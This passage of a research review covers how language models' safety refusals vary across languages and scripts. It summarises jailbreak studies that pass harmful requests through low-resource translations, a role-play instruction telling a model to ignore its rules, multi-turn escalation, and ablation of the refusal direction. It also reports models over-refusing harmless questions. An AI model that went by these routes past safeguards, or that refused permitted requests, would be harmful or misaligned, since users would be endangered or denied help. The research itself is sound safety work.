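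Llama 3.1's losses were larger in the multilingual study, but the tasks were different too, so this doesn't prove that other languages are more fragile. Comparisons within that study are more informative. Losses were smaller in English than in most other languages, and Ghosh and Jyothi report that languages with more fragmented text were significantly more sensitive to changes in how the text was cut. They say they can't tell whether vocabulary, training data or something else is responsible.

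Random cuts usually make the text longer, which could itself cause errors. Ghosh and Jyothi therefore repeated a test of science questions using only alternatives with nearly the same number of tokens as the original, at most 5% more. Some of the results, with Qwen3's accuracy in percent, are these:

| Language | Usual cuts | Other cuts, similar length |
|---|---|---|
| English | 88.0 | 87.9 |
| Chinese | 86.9 | 86.7 |
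| Russian | 82.9 | 81.1 |
| Arabic | 78.3 | 73.0 |
| Hindi | 66.9 | 62.5 |
| Nepali | 57.6 | 50.8 |
| Basque | 45.6 | 41.1 |

They conclude that the loss largely persists when length stays the same, but on average less than half of it remained. Average accuracy across the 24 languages in this test was 78.3% with the usual cuts, 75.5% with alternatives of similar length and about 72% with unrestricted random cuts. The alternatives of similar length may also keep more of the original tokens, so the comparison doesn't cleanly separate the effects of length and position. It does show that moving the cuts can reduce accuracy without adding many tokens. This loss is several points in Arabic, Hindi, Nepali and Basque, while English is unaffected.

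Further training on varied cuts made Qwen3 more accurate but not much less sensitive to how words were cut. Ghosh and Jyothi trained it on about 1,100 English science questions, each cut in 30 different ways. Its average accuracy across languages rose from 78.3% to 81.8% with the usual cuts and from 71.8% to 74.8% with random ones. Switching from the usual cuts to random ones still lowered its accuracy by 8 to 9% in relative terms.

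All these experiments measure how a model copes with unfamiliar tokens, and this isn't the same as the effect of ordinary fragmentation. An Odia sentence may take ten times as many tokens as its English translation, but the model has seen Odia cut in that way throughout its training. (Unfamiliar cuts can also get harmful English requests past a model's refusals, as Ghosh and Jyothi note.)

Nine languages, including Armenian, Bengali and Gujarati, had to be left out of the main comparison because Qwen3's tokenizer already cuts them almost into single characters. An average Gujarati sentence can be cut in only about 13 ways with Qwen3's vocabulary, while the number for Gemma 3 has some 60 digits. Many Armenian sentences have just one possible segmentation with Qwen3, so there was nothing to compare and Ghosh and Jyothi report no results for Armenian. For several of the others, they give the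 accuracy on science questions separately:

| Language | Qwen3, usual cuts | Qwen3, single characters | Gemma 3, usual cuts | Gemma 3, single characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengali | 57.7 | 53.0 | 65.6 | 47.0 |
| Gujarati | 54.3 | 52.8 | 60.8 | 50.3 |
| Tamil | 36.1 | 31.8 | 40.8 | 31.3 |
| Telugu | 42.7 | 42.0 | 44.8 | 36.0 |

Gemma 3 is more accurate than Qwen3 in all four languages when it receives its usual, longer tokens. When it receives single characters instead, its accuracy drops by 9 to 19 points and falls below Qwen3's. Qwen3 has always had to read these languages nearly character by character, and has evidently learned to combine the small pieces. Fragmentation may still reduce Qwen3's accuracy, which might have matched Gemma 3's with longer tokens, but the two models also differ in size and training data. Qwen3's vocabulary doesn't contain longer tokens for Armenian, so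 measuring the effect of fragmentation there would require a model trained with a different tokenizer.

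## How does refusal differ across languages and scripts?

In 2023, GPT-4 refused 99% of a set of harmful requests in English but only 17% of the same requests in Zulu. Simply translating a harmful request is less likely to get past newer models, but most still do worse in languages with little training data, and some also refuse harmless questions in those languages. Both kinds of error are hard to measure because a model that can barely process a language may appear very safe or very dangerous, depending on how researchers count nonsensical answers.

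### ChatGPT and GPT-4 in 2023

Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, had native speakers translate 315 harmful English requests into nine languages. They sent every version to ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, and to GPT-4. They translated the answers into English with Google Translate and had GPT-4 classify each one as safe, unsafe or invalid. Refusals count as safe, and answers that are unnatural or unrelated to the request count as invalid. These are the shares of unsafe answers:

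| Language | Usual script | Share of Common Crawl | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Latin | above 1% | 0.6% | 1.0% |
| Chinese | Chinese | above 1% | 2.2% | 3.5% |
| Italian | Latin | above 1% | 2.9% | 2.5% |
| Vietnamese | Latin | above 1% | 7.9% | 4.8% |
| Arabic | Arabic | 0.1 to 1% | 6.0% | 3.5% |
| Korean | Korean | 0.1 to 1% | 9.8% | 3.8% |
| Thai | Thai | 0.1 to 1% | 18.1% | 5.1% |
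| Swahili | Latin | below 0.1% | 7.9% | 6.3% |
| Javanese | Latin | below 0.1% | 8.6% | 11.4% |
| Bengali | Bengali | below 0.1% | 28.3% | 12.7% |

ChatGPT gave unsafe answers most often in Bengali and Thai, neither of which shares its script with a better-resourced language. Swahili and Javanese have less text than Thai but had less than half its rate of unsafe answers, so script seems to matter here as well as the amount of data. This pattern mostly disappears in GPT-4. The rate for Thai drops to about that for Vietnamese, and Javanese, in Latin script, has almost as high a rate as Bengali. Both models use the same tokenizer, so the Thai requests were split into the same fragments for each. Fragmentation alone therefore can't determine the rate, although a stronger model may cope better with it.

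Deng and colleagues retrained ChatGPT on 50 examples, 15 of them harmful requests, in each of ten languages. Its average rate of unsafe responses outside English fell from 10.2% to 4.0% with the tokenizer unchanged.

Adding a popular English role-play instruction that tells the model to ignore its rules nearly eliminated the differences between languages. ChatGPT then gave unsafe answers to about 80% of requests in high-, medium- and low-resource languages alike, and to 72% in English.

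Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023), in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, tested 520 requests in twelve languages, using machine translation in both directions and classifying the answers by hand. Their best-known result is an attack success rate of 79% for low-resource languages. That figure combines four languages and counts a request as successful if any one of the four versions gets a harmful answer. The rates for single languages are lower:

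| Language | Usual script | Harmful | Refused | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zulu | Latin | 53.1% | 17.1% | 29.8% |
| Scottish Gaelic | Latin | 43.1% | 45.2% | 11.7% |
| Hmong | Latin | 28.9% | 4.6% | 66.5% |
| Guarani | Latin | 16.0% | 18.3% | 65.8% |
| Bengali | Bengali | 13.3% | 80.8% | 6.0% |
| Thai | Thai | 10.4% | 86.0% | 3.7% |
| Hebrew | Hebrew | 7.1% | 91.9% | 1.0% |
| Hindi | Devanagari | 6.5% | 91.9% | 1.5% |
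| Arabic | Arabic | 3.7% | 93.9% | 2.5% |
| Chinese | Chinese | 2.7% | 96.0% | 1.4% |
| Ukrainian | Cyrillic | 2.3% | 96.0% | 1.7% |
| Italian | Latin | 0.6% | 99.2% | 0.2% |
| English | Latin | 1.0% | 99.0% | 0.0% |

The four worst languages normally use Latin letters, so a model's refusals can fail badly even in a common script. Among the other languages, the rates roughly follow fragmentation. GPT-4's tokenizer fragments Hindi and Thai far more than Chinese or Italian. But the web also has much less Hindi and Thai, so these results can't separate the effect of fragmentation from the effect of scarce text. Yong and colleagues say that they show how the attack works but not why.

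### What changed in newer models

Simply translating a harmful request now seems to bypass refusal less often. *Multilingual Jailbreaking of LLMs Using Low-Resource Languages* (Marx and Dunaiski, May 2026) reports tests of seven commercial models in Afrikaans, Swahili, Xhosa and Zulu. The models, which included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3, were already fairly old by then. On 47 of the requests collected by Deng and colleagues, only DeepSeek had a harmful response rate above 10% in any language, with 17.4% in Zulu and 13.0% in Swahili.

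The improvement is smaller than Marx and Dunaiski suggest. They compare their Swahili results with a rate of 83.49% for GPT-3.5 in 2023, but that figure comes from the tests with the added role-play instruction. Without it, the rate was 7.94%, which left little room for improvement. The Zulu results are better evidence of progress. GPT-4 answered 53% of harmful Zulu requests in 2023, and six of the seven newer models answered at most 10%, although the two studies used different requests.

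In these single-request tests, language clearly affected whether a model gave an unrelated or nonsensical answer. Its effect on harmful answers was not statistically significant (p = 0.089). But the test used so few requests that it could easily have missed a real difference, and every model gave harmful answers least often in English.

Longer conversations were much more effective. Marx and Dunaiski took 55 conversations in which people had gradually led a model towards a harmful answer, and sent machine translations of them to the same seven models. On average, the conversations succeeded most often in English (73%), followed by Afrikaans (69%), Swahili (62%), Zulu (49%) and Xhosa (46%). The models gave more gibberish and unrelated answers in Zulu and Xhosa, so the lower rates there probably don't mean that the safeguards were stronger.

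Faruna (2026) reports a much larger gap in *LSR*, a benchmark for West African languages. Gemini 2.5 Flash refused about 90% of harmful requests in English, 55% in Yoruba, 50% in Igbo, 40% in Hausa and 35% in Igala. The real gap may be considerably smaller. The English requests are blunt questions, while the others ask for the same information inside a story, a historical account or a record of local customs. The program that detected refusals looked for English phrases such as "I cannot" and treated very short answers as refusals, so it would count a long refusal in Hausa as a harmful answer. With only 14 requests per language, each one also changes the rate by about seven percentage points.

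Faruna suggests tokenization as part of the explanation but doesn't measure it. All four languages use Latin letters, though Yoruba and Igbo add marks that could increase the number of tokens.

Companies publish few results by language. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* (2025) covers single requests in English only. According to a third-party summary of the system card's appendix, *Section 8*, the later Claude Mythos Preview answered 97.84% of harmful requests harmlessly and refused 0.06% of harmless ones. The summary describes the differences between the seven tested languages (Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian) as minimal, but none of these is a low-resource language. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic again claims high rates of harmless answers and few over-refusals.

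Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reports "Multilingual Safety" as a single number, a change of about 0.1 percentage points from Gemini 3.0 Pro. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) includes an initial multilingual evaluation, but it covers models that OpenAI recommends for classifying content rather than chatting with users.

A model can have a high average safety score across languages and still do badly in one of them. In their 2025 survey of safety research, Yong and colleagues recalculated older results for ten languages. ChatGPT had the best average harmlessness score, 85.6, but scored only 62.6 in Bengali. Google's PaLM 2 had a lower average, 82.2, but never scored below 70.1. The survey also looked at 24 leading models with published system reports. Twenty supported many languages, but only five of the reports described multilingual safety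 training and red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful answers.

### Errors in both directions

A model can also fail by refusing harmless requests. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri (2026), in *IndicSafe*, tested for both errors in 12 South Asian languages. They wrote 500 prompts in English about subjects such as caste, religion, health and politics, including 125 harmless questions like "What's the capital of Kerala?". Native speakers translated all of them. Ten models answered each prompt in each language, and GPT-4o labeled the 60,000 answers as safe, unsafe, refusal or ambiguous. Results for five of the models show how much they differ:

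| Model | Safe | Unsafe | Refusal | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-3 | 83.7% | 1.0% | 12.4% | 3.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.4% | 2.6% | 27.1% | 10.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 58.5% | 20.7% | 16.1% | 4.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 12.9% | 45.5% | 35.3% | 6.4% |
| Qwen1.5, 7 billion | 4.6% | 49.5% | 16.0% | 30.0% |

Mistral 7B had the highest refusal rate of the ten models and nearly the highest rate of unsafe answers. It refused 61.6% of the harmless questions in Punjabi, 30.4% in Bengali and 24.0% in Odia. Llama 4 refused 23.2% of those in Telugu. Qwen1.5 refused the most in Hindi, at 33.6%, compared with 23.2% in Marathi and 22.4% in Nepali. All three languages are written in Devanagari, and Hindi has the most training text, so neither a rare script nor scarce data explains this order.

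In Pattnayak and Chowdhuri's main result, a model's answers to the same prompt got the same label in all 12 languages only 12.8% of the time. One different label is enough to break the agreement, so this figure can be low even when most of the labels match. If each version had an independent 84% chance of getting the usual label, all twelve would agree for only about 12% of prompts. Repeating a prompt in a single language would also produce some disagreement, since the models' answers were partly random and the judge made mistakes.

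GPT-4o was instructed to label factually incorrect answers "unsafe" as well as harmful ones, so a wrong capital for Kerala would count as unsafe. A quarter of the prompts were harmless, but under 5% of Qwen1.5's answers were labeled safe. Even if all of those were answers to harmless prompts, more than 80% of its answers to such prompts got another label. Much of its "unsafe" score must therefore come from poor command of the languages.

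Ambiguous answers were most common in Odia, where they made up 53.8% of Qwen1.5's answers and between 33% and 38% of those from four other models. Fragmentation may have caused some of this, and could make Odia appear less safe, because Pattnayak and Chowdhuri limited every answer to 200 tokens. If a tokenizer needs ten times as many tokens for Odia as for English, an Odia answer would be cut off after the equivalent of 20 English tokens, often in the middle of the first sentence. The guidelines for human reviewers class incomplete answers as ambiguous, and GPT-4o labeled one Kannada answer ambiguous because it was incomplete.

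### Why the tokenizer check can't rule out fragmentation

Pattnayak and Chowdhuri considered whether tokenization caused the differences between languages. They ran 5,000 of their prompts through the tokenizers of two older multilingual models, IndicBERT and XLM-R, and counted unknown tokens, which are placeholders for text that a tokenizer can't represent. They found none in any language and concluded in the appendix that "script coverage is not the source of safety drift".

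Fragmentation normally produces no unknown tokens, so a test for unknown tokens doesn't rule it out. Even Mistral's Tekken, which has no Odia tokens and has to spell the script in bytes, would get a perfect score.

The check also used the wrong tokenizers. None of the ten tested models uses the vocabulary of IndicBERT or XLM-R, and both handle Indian scripts unusually well. The prompts averaged 1.33 tokens per word with IndicBERT and 1.47 with XLM-R, while GPT-4o's tokenizer produces 6.79 per word for Odia. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri describe the remaining differences as "primarily segmentation granularity", which means fragmentation. To test its effect, they would have needed token counts from the tokenizers of the models that gave the answers.

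### When nonsense counts as refusal

In most studies, researchers must decide how to handle answers that are neither harmful nor a real refusal. GPT-4 often responded to Hmong and Guarani requests by naming the language or translating the request into English. At other times it repeated phrases or misunderstood a word, for example taking a hacking "script" to mean a theatre script.

Whether researchers count unclear answers can change how languages rank. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 28.9% of all Hmong requests, a much lower share than for Zulu. When unclear answers are excluded, the share is 86% for Hmong and 76% for Zulu. The first calculation measures how often an attacker succeeds, and the second is closer to measuring how the model behaves once it has understood enough to respond.

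In Deng and colleagues' tests, Llama 2 seemed safer than GPT-4 because it gave unsafe answers to only 2.8% of requests outside English. However, 22.5% of its answers were invalid, including 40.6% in Bengali and 44.4% in Thai. Other scoring systems can make invalid answers look dangerous. In a 2025 survey, Yong and colleagues attribute the model Vicuna's harmlessness score of 18.4 in Bengali to "unsafe behaviour". With a different set of requests, Deng and colleagues found that 74.6% of Vicuna's Bengali answers were invalid and 23.5% were unsafe.

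The clearest example of refusal without understanding comes from a study of Hausa published in October 2026. In *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages*, Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues gave 500 harmful and 200 harmless Hausa prompts to Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters. Gemini judged the responses to harmful prompts as either safe or unsafe, so any response that wasn't harmful counted as a refusal. Before any training on Hausa safety data, the model was counted as refusing every harmful request, but Gemini rated 96.2% of these refusals as low-quality Hausa, and often the model hadn't responded to the request at all.

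The researchers then trained the model on refusals in Hausa, using 3,000 examples that people had corrected, with or without another 7,000 raw machine translations. They also applied direct preference optimization to each version. Quality is scored from 0 to 1:

| Version | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | Quality of refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Hausa safety training | 100% | 9.6% | 0.02 |
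| 3,000 examples | 100% | 40.5% | 0.24 |
| 3,000 examples, then preference training | 100% | 11.0% | 0.02 |
| 10,000 examples | 100% | 24.5% | 0.35 |
| 10,000 examples, then preference training | 100% | 11.0% | 0.04 |

The refusal rate is the same in every row, so it can't show whether training made the model safer. The other columns show that the first kind of training improved the model's Hausa but made it refuse many more harmless prompts. Preference training removed most of those false refusals, but also nearly all of the improvement in language quality.

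The figures for harmless prompts need some caution because they don't match the described scoring. The judge was supposed to label each answer helpful, partly helpful or refused, with partly helpful answers counting half. If only 9.6% of the untrained model's answers were refusals, its helpfulness score would be at least 0.45, but the reported score is 0.256. Some answers must have fallen outside the three labels, or the researchers counted false refusals differently.

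Hausa uses Latin letters, so this kind of empty refusal doesn't require a rare script. It does seem to require a weak model, because a model has to handle a language fairly well before it can give harmful answers in it. In Faruna's test, Gemini 2.5 Flash refused only about 40% of harmful Hausa requests, and Faruna documents a case in which it gave instructions for killing people in a household, presented as a historical drama.

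A model's poor understanding of a language can also protect it from an attack. When Deng and colleagues translated the role-play instruction as well as the request, ChatGPT's average rate of unsafe answers fell from 80.9% to 58.7%, with the largest drop in low-resource languages. They suspect that the model no longer fully understood the instruction to break its rules.

### Translators and judges

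Machine translation can distort a harmful request so much that it is no longer harmful or no longer recognizable as harmful. In the nine languages Deng and colleagues tested, using machine instead of human translation made little difference to how often ChatGPT gave unsafe answers, which was 11.2% of the time for machine-translated requests and 10.2% for human-translated ones.

Marx and Dunaiski argue that translation quality is the critical factor in low-resource languages. In their automated conversations, success correlated strongly with three measures of translation quality (r = 0.87 to 0.92). They then had people correct the opening message and continue the conversation themselves. Success rates rose by 12 to 13 percentage points in Xhosa and Zulu and by 20 in Afrikaans, but also by 15 in English, where there was nothing to translate. Most of the increase may have come from the testers'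 ability to adapt to each answer, which the automated system couldn't do. Success also depended heavily on the individual tester's skill, with one Zulu speaker succeeding in 29% of conversations and another in 79%.

Judging the answers introduces further errors. Researchers often measure agreement between a judge and human reviewers with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In a preliminary test by Deng and colleagues, GPT-4 reached 0.86 when it judged answers translated into English. In *IndicSafe*, GPT-4o judged answers in the original languages and averaged 0.64, though it had four labels to choose from and many of the prompts were borderline. Agreement was highest for Hindi (0.69) and lowest for Nepali (0.57), although both use the same script. Agreement for Odia was 0.61.

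In a separate review of 400 *IndicSafe* answers, 33 unsafe answers had been labeled safe and 15 harmless ones unsafe. GPT-4o's tokenizer also fragments Odia, so if fragmentation makes harmful text harder to recognize, it could affect GPT-4o as a judge as well as the model being tested.

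## Is a harmful request in a rare script recognized as harmful?

Models often recognize a harmful request in a rare script as harmful, but too weakly to refuse it. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) tested the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 on 572 harmful requests. The model refused 90% of them in English and 31% in Khmer. Its activations still separated the harmful Khmer requests from harmless ones far better than chance.

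A model can fail to refuse for three reasons. Suppose someone asks in Khmer how to build a bomb. The model may not represent what the request means, perhaps because its early layers never combine the fragments of the word for "bomb". It may represent the meaning but not represent the request as harmful. Or it may represent the request as harmful, but too weakly to cause a refusal. Researchers look at the model's activations to tell these cases apart.

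### Directions, scores and thresholds

To find the refusal direction, researchers record the model's activations for a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, always at the same layer and token position. They average each set, subtract the harmless average from the harmful one, and divide the result by its length:

refusal direction = (harmful average − harmless average) ÷ length of the difference

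A request's score is the projection of its activation onto this direction. To calculate it, they multiply each value in the activation by the matching value in the direction and add up the products. Real activations have thousands of values, but two are enough for an example. If the English averages are (6, 3) and (2, 0), the difference is (4, 3), its length is 5, and the direction is (0.8, 0.6). An average harmful English request then scores 6 × 0.8 + 3 × 0.6 = 6.6. These are the scores for English and three invented languages:

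| Language | Harmful request | Harmless request | Harmful score | Harmless score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | (6, 3) | (2, 0) | 6.6 | 1.6 |
| A | (3, 1) | (1, 0) | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| B | (−2, 5) | (1, 1) | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| C | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 1.4 | 1.4 |

If the model refuses whenever the score is above 4, it refuses only the English request. In language A, the harmful request still scores higher than the harmless one, and a threshold of 2 would separate them. In language B, the two activations are far apart, but the difference between them is at right angles to the English direction, so it doesn't affect the score. In language C, the two activations don't differ.

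A linear probe is a simple classifier that learns from labeled examples how much weight to give each activation value. A probe trained on language B would perfectly separate harmful from harmless requests in that language, although the English direction can't. Researchers often report a probe's AUC, the probability that it scores a random harmful request higher than a random harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. A high AUC means that the activations contain information about whether a request is harmful, but the model may not use it.

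Researchers test whether the model uses a direction by changing its activations while it runs. They can remove the direction, which sets every request's score to zero, or add some of it. Adding 2 units to the harmful request in language A would raise its score from 3 to 5, enough for the model to refuse. The same addition would also make the model refuse any harmless request that scored above 2.

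### Does one direction work in every language?

*Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested the method in 14 languages and seven scripts, using machine translations of the same English prompts. Llama 3.1 8B answered 1.9% of the harmful prompts in English, 10.0% in Thai, 29.2% in Korean and 82.9% in Yoruba.

They then removed a direction that they had calculated from English prompts alone, and the models answered far more harmful prompts in every language. Even in Yoruba, where Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters already answered 57%, the rate rose to 87%. Directions calculated from German, Chinese or Thai prompts worked about as well, raising the rate to around 90% or more in the languages that the models normally handle safely. None of the other 13 languages uses the Thai script, so the mechanism that produces refusals doesn't seem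 to be specific to one script.

Wang and colleagues calculated each direction only from harmful prompts the model was already inclined to refuse. This is a reasonable way to identify how a model represents refusal, but it leaves out the prompts the model fails to recognize as harmful. They also found that harmful and harmless prompts were often poorly separated outside English, and suggest that this is why translated requests get past a refusal mechanism shared across the languages.

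Yoruba was their only clearly low-resource language. In October 2026, Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, added Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik, using Qwen2.5 with 14 billion parameters. The first three columns of figures are the shares of harmful prompts that the model answered:

| Language | Unchanged model | English direction removed | Language's own direction removed | Silhouette score |
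|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.9% | 99.8% | 99.8% | 0.356 |
| Belarusian | 24.7% | 99.8% | 95.5% | 0.169 |
| Tajik | 92.0% | 99.1% | 92.0% | 0.065 |
| Bashkir | 87.9% | 97.7% | 72.2% | 0.046 |

The silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1, is higher when harmful and harmless prompts form two distinct groups. By this measure the model barely separates them in Tajik and Bashkir.

The English direction works in all four languages, and removing it eliminates most of the few refusals that remain in Tajik and Bashkir. But the directions calculated from Tajik and Bashkir prompts hardly work anywhere. Removing the Bashkir direction raised the rate in English only from 4.9% to 5.9%, while removing the Belarusian one raised it to 93.2%. Ivanova concludes that how universal a direction is depends on how well the model refuses in the language it was calculated from.

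The method may account for part of this. If the procedure keeps only prompts that the model leans towards refusing, few will be left to average in a language where it answers 92% of them, and the resulting direction will be noisy. The match with English also depends on the layer. Ivanova took the directions from layer 30, where the Bashkir direction is almost at right angles to the English one. The Bashkir direction matches better in layers 35 to 40, and the Tajik direction in layers 20 to 25.

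Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik all use Cyrillic, so an unfamiliar script can't explain why the model refuses so much more often in Belarusian than in the other two. The three languages may still differ in token count. Ivanova tested only one model and relied on knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Farsi to check the machine translations, which helps least with Bashkir.

### Recognizing harm and deciding to refuse

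Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found that where in the text researchers record the activation affects what they measure. A chat model receives each request inside a template that adds a few special tokens after the user's last word. Zhao and colleagues compared activations at the last token of the request with those at the last token of the template, in three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

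When the models answered harmful requests or refused harmless ones, their activations at the end of the request still grouped by whether the request was harmful. At the end of the template, the activations instead grouped by whether the model was about to answer or refuse. Without the template's closing tokens, Llama 3's refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 96.0% to 58.9%, and Qwen2's from 98.0% to 81.3%.

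To check that the harmfulness and refusal directions have different effects, the researchers followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm. For a harmless request, such as how to "kill the lights" in a room, the correct answer is no. The model tended to answer yes when they added the harmfulness direction, taken from the end of the request, but still answered no when they added the refusal direction. A model can therefore represent a request as harmful and still answer it.

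These experiments don't compare languages, but they affect how to interpret the multilingual results. Aziz and colleagues calculate their "harmfulness direction" in nearly the same way that Wang and colleagues calculate the refusal direction, and both use activations from the end of the prompt. According to Zhao and colleagues, activations there mostly reflect whether the model will refuse. A low score could therefore mean that the model didn't recognize the harm, or that it recognized the harm earlier but the signal didn't carry over to the end of the prompt.

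### Is the harm signal lost or only too weak?

In *Minionese*, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) argue that both happen, and that which one dominates depends on how much text a language has. They used Google Translate to translate 385 harmful prompts into 17 languages, then sorted these languages and English into four tiers, from Tier 1 (English, Spanish, Chinese, German and French) to Tier 4 (Yoruba, Zulu, Scottish Gaelic, Guaraní and Javanese). Each harmful prompt has a harmless counterpart with the same structure. For example, "inciting violence or harm towards" a group becomes "encouraging peace and support toward" it. The benchmark also includes prompts that mix languages, change script or go through several rounds of translation, but the results here are for plain translation.

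The models tested were Llama 3.1 and Aya Expanse, each with 8 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5, with 7 billion. Llama answered an average of about 8% of the harmful prompts in Tier 1. It answered 15% in Hindi, 97% in Zulu, 98% in Scottish Gaelic and 100% in Yoruba. Qwen answered 75% in Yoruba, 90% in Scottish Gaelic and 96% in Swahili. Aya, which Cohere built for multilingual use, answered 14% in Korean but 95% in Swahili. Tier 4 averages were close to 80% for Llama, 55% for Qwen and 35% for Aya.

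The worst results are in languages normally written in Latin letters, including all of Tier 4, as in the tests of GPT-4 by Yong and colleagues. Llama's rate for Hindi, which is written in Devanagari, is far lower than for any of the three Tier 4 languages above.

Probes trained separately for each language had an AUC of at least 0.85 in Tiers 1 to 3, starting from the early layers. In two of the models, harmful Swahili prompts got past refusals almost every time, even though a probe could distinguish them from harmless ones. Ifebi and colleagues call this subthreshold activation, and it matches language A in the example above. In Tier 4 the probes did worse, and for Yoruba and Zulu they approached chance in the late layers. There the harm signal itself seems to deteriorate, as in language C.

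They also measured the first principal angle between the probe subspaces for each language and English, which is the smallest angle between any direction in one and any direction in the other. At 0° the two languages would share a direction for harmfulness, and at 90° they would share none. The angle was 40 to 65° in Tier 1, depending on the model, and 85 to 90° in Tier 4. At 87°, only about 5% of a signal's length points in the English direction, so the model's refusal mechanism would remain intact but receive almost no input, as in language B.

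This angle is weaker evidence than it looks. Two random directions in a space with 4,096 dimensions are nearly always within a few degrees of a right angle, so a badly fitted probe would give almost the same result as a real but separate harm signal. With 770 prompts per language and thousands of values to weigh, many different probes fit the data equally well. That would also explain why even the Tier 1 languages are 40 to 65° from English, whereas Wang and colleagues found roughly parallel directions by comparing averages instead of probes.

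Some results don't fit the theory well. If a weak harm signal caused the missing refusals, languages with a stronger harm signal should have a stronger refusal signal. The two signals were positively correlated in Qwen (r = 0.53) but negatively correlated in Llama (r = −0.68) and Aya (r = −0.79). The researchers also used the same refusal threshold of 0.95 for all three models, although the gap between harmful and harmless English prompts along the main direction was 9.7 in Qwen and only 2.8 in Llama. They describe their evidence as correlational because they didn't change any activations to see whether refusals returned.

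Aziz and colleagues did. They extended the prompts of Wang and colleagues to 23 languages and divided them by share of Common Crawl. Averaged over three models, refusal of harmful requests was 87.9% in the ten high-resource languages, 78.9% in seven medium-resource ones and 43.9% in six low-resource ones. Four of those six have scripts that no high-resource language uses: Amharic, Burmese, Khmer and Sinhala. In each cell, the first figure is the share of harmful requests refused and the second the share of harmless ones:

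| Language | Qwen2.5, 7 billion | Gemma 2, 9 billion | Llama 3.1, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 89.5% / 0.4% | 97.9% / 2.0% | 92.7% / 0.4% |
| Swahili | 22.9% / 9.0% | 86.2% / 1.0% | 38.6% / 0.8% |
| Amharic | 4.4% / 5.4% | 72.7% / 14.4% | 9.8% / 7.0% |
| Burmese | 29.5% / 8.4% | 54.9% / 3.8% | 40.2% / 8.0% |
| Khmer | 31.1% / 7.0% | 74.3% / 5.4% | 44.8% / 5.2% |
| Sinhala | 41.4% / 11.6% | 67.0% / 5.8% | 40.9% / 4.8% |
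| Yoruba | 43.5% / 39.8% | 66.6% / 30.4% | 20.8% / 9.8% |

They calculated a single direction from all ten high-resource languages and used it to score requests in the other languages. This is a stricter test than training a separate probe for each language, because the direction came from other languages. The AUC was above 0.85 in most languages and far above chance in all of them. Harmful requests still scored higher than harmless ones, but harmful requests in the low-resource languages scored lower than those in English or German. Most of these languages therefore resemble language A.

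Aziz and colleagues restored many of the missing refusals by adding the direction to the activations, and languages with less data needed more of it. This alone doesn't prove that the model had recognized the harm, because adding enough of the direction makes a model refuse harmless requests too. The scores are better evidence of recognition, but the shift in scores doesn't explain every failure. In a later experiment with a calibrated version of the method, a classifier identified 83.6% of the harmful Amharic requests to Qwen, and the researchers strengthened the signal for those. Even so, 52.1% of all the harmful requests were correctly identified but not refused.

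### Why the two studies disagree about Yoruba

Both studies tested Yoruba with the same versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5. Ifebi and colleagues found that the harm signal nearly disappeared in the late layers, but Aziz and colleagues could still detect it.

The choice of layers explains part of the difference. Aziz and colleagues took their scores from layer 10 of 32 in Llama and layer 15 of 28 in Qwen, where removing the direction reduced refusals most. A signal could be present at those layers and fade in later ones.

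The choice of harmless prompts probably matters more. Aziz and colleagues took their harmful prompts from safety benchmarks and their harmless ones from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. A model that detected only that a Yoruba request involved crime could tell most of these apart. Ifebi and colleagues changed only the harmful phrase, so their probes had to detect that phrase in otherwise similar sentences. Both results could be correct if models represent the general topic in low-resource languages but not the finer distinction. A model needs the finer distinction to refuse well, because one that reacts to the topic alone will also refuse harmless questions about it.

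Unlike the AUC values, the refusal rates depend heavily on the judge. Wang et al. and Ifebi et al. translated the answers into English and used a classifier called WildGuard, while Aziz et al. had GPT-4o mini judge answers in the original language. The effect is clearest in Korean, where GPT-4o mini judged that Llama 3.1 had refused 50.5% of the harmful requests, while two other classifiers put the rate for the same answers at 57.5% and 95.6%. A human check of 600 answers in the low-resource languages agreed with GPT-4o mini 92.5% of the time, and most of its errors were answers it wrongly counted as refusals.

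### A more pessimistic result from four African languages

In August 2026, Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, reported that almost none of the English refusal signal carries over to Amharic, Hausa, Swahili or Twi. They measured the gap between the average scores of harmful and harmless prompts along the English direction, as a percentage of the same gap in English. In the invented example, language A would retain (3.0 − 0.8) ÷ (6.6 − 1.6) = 44%, and languages B and C would retain nothing. A negative value means that the harmful prompts scored lower than the harmless ones. These are their results for literal translations:

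| Language | Script | Mistral, 7 billion | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Qwen2.5, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | Ge'ez | 2.1% | −7.4% | −1.2% |
| Hausa | Latin | −0.6% | −1.6% | 1.0% |
| Swahili | Latin | −7.4% | 27.3% | −1.1% |
| Twi | Latin | 3.7% | 5.8% | 8.6% |

Only Swahili in Llama retains more than 10%. The researchers see this as strong evidence against a harm signal that all languages share.

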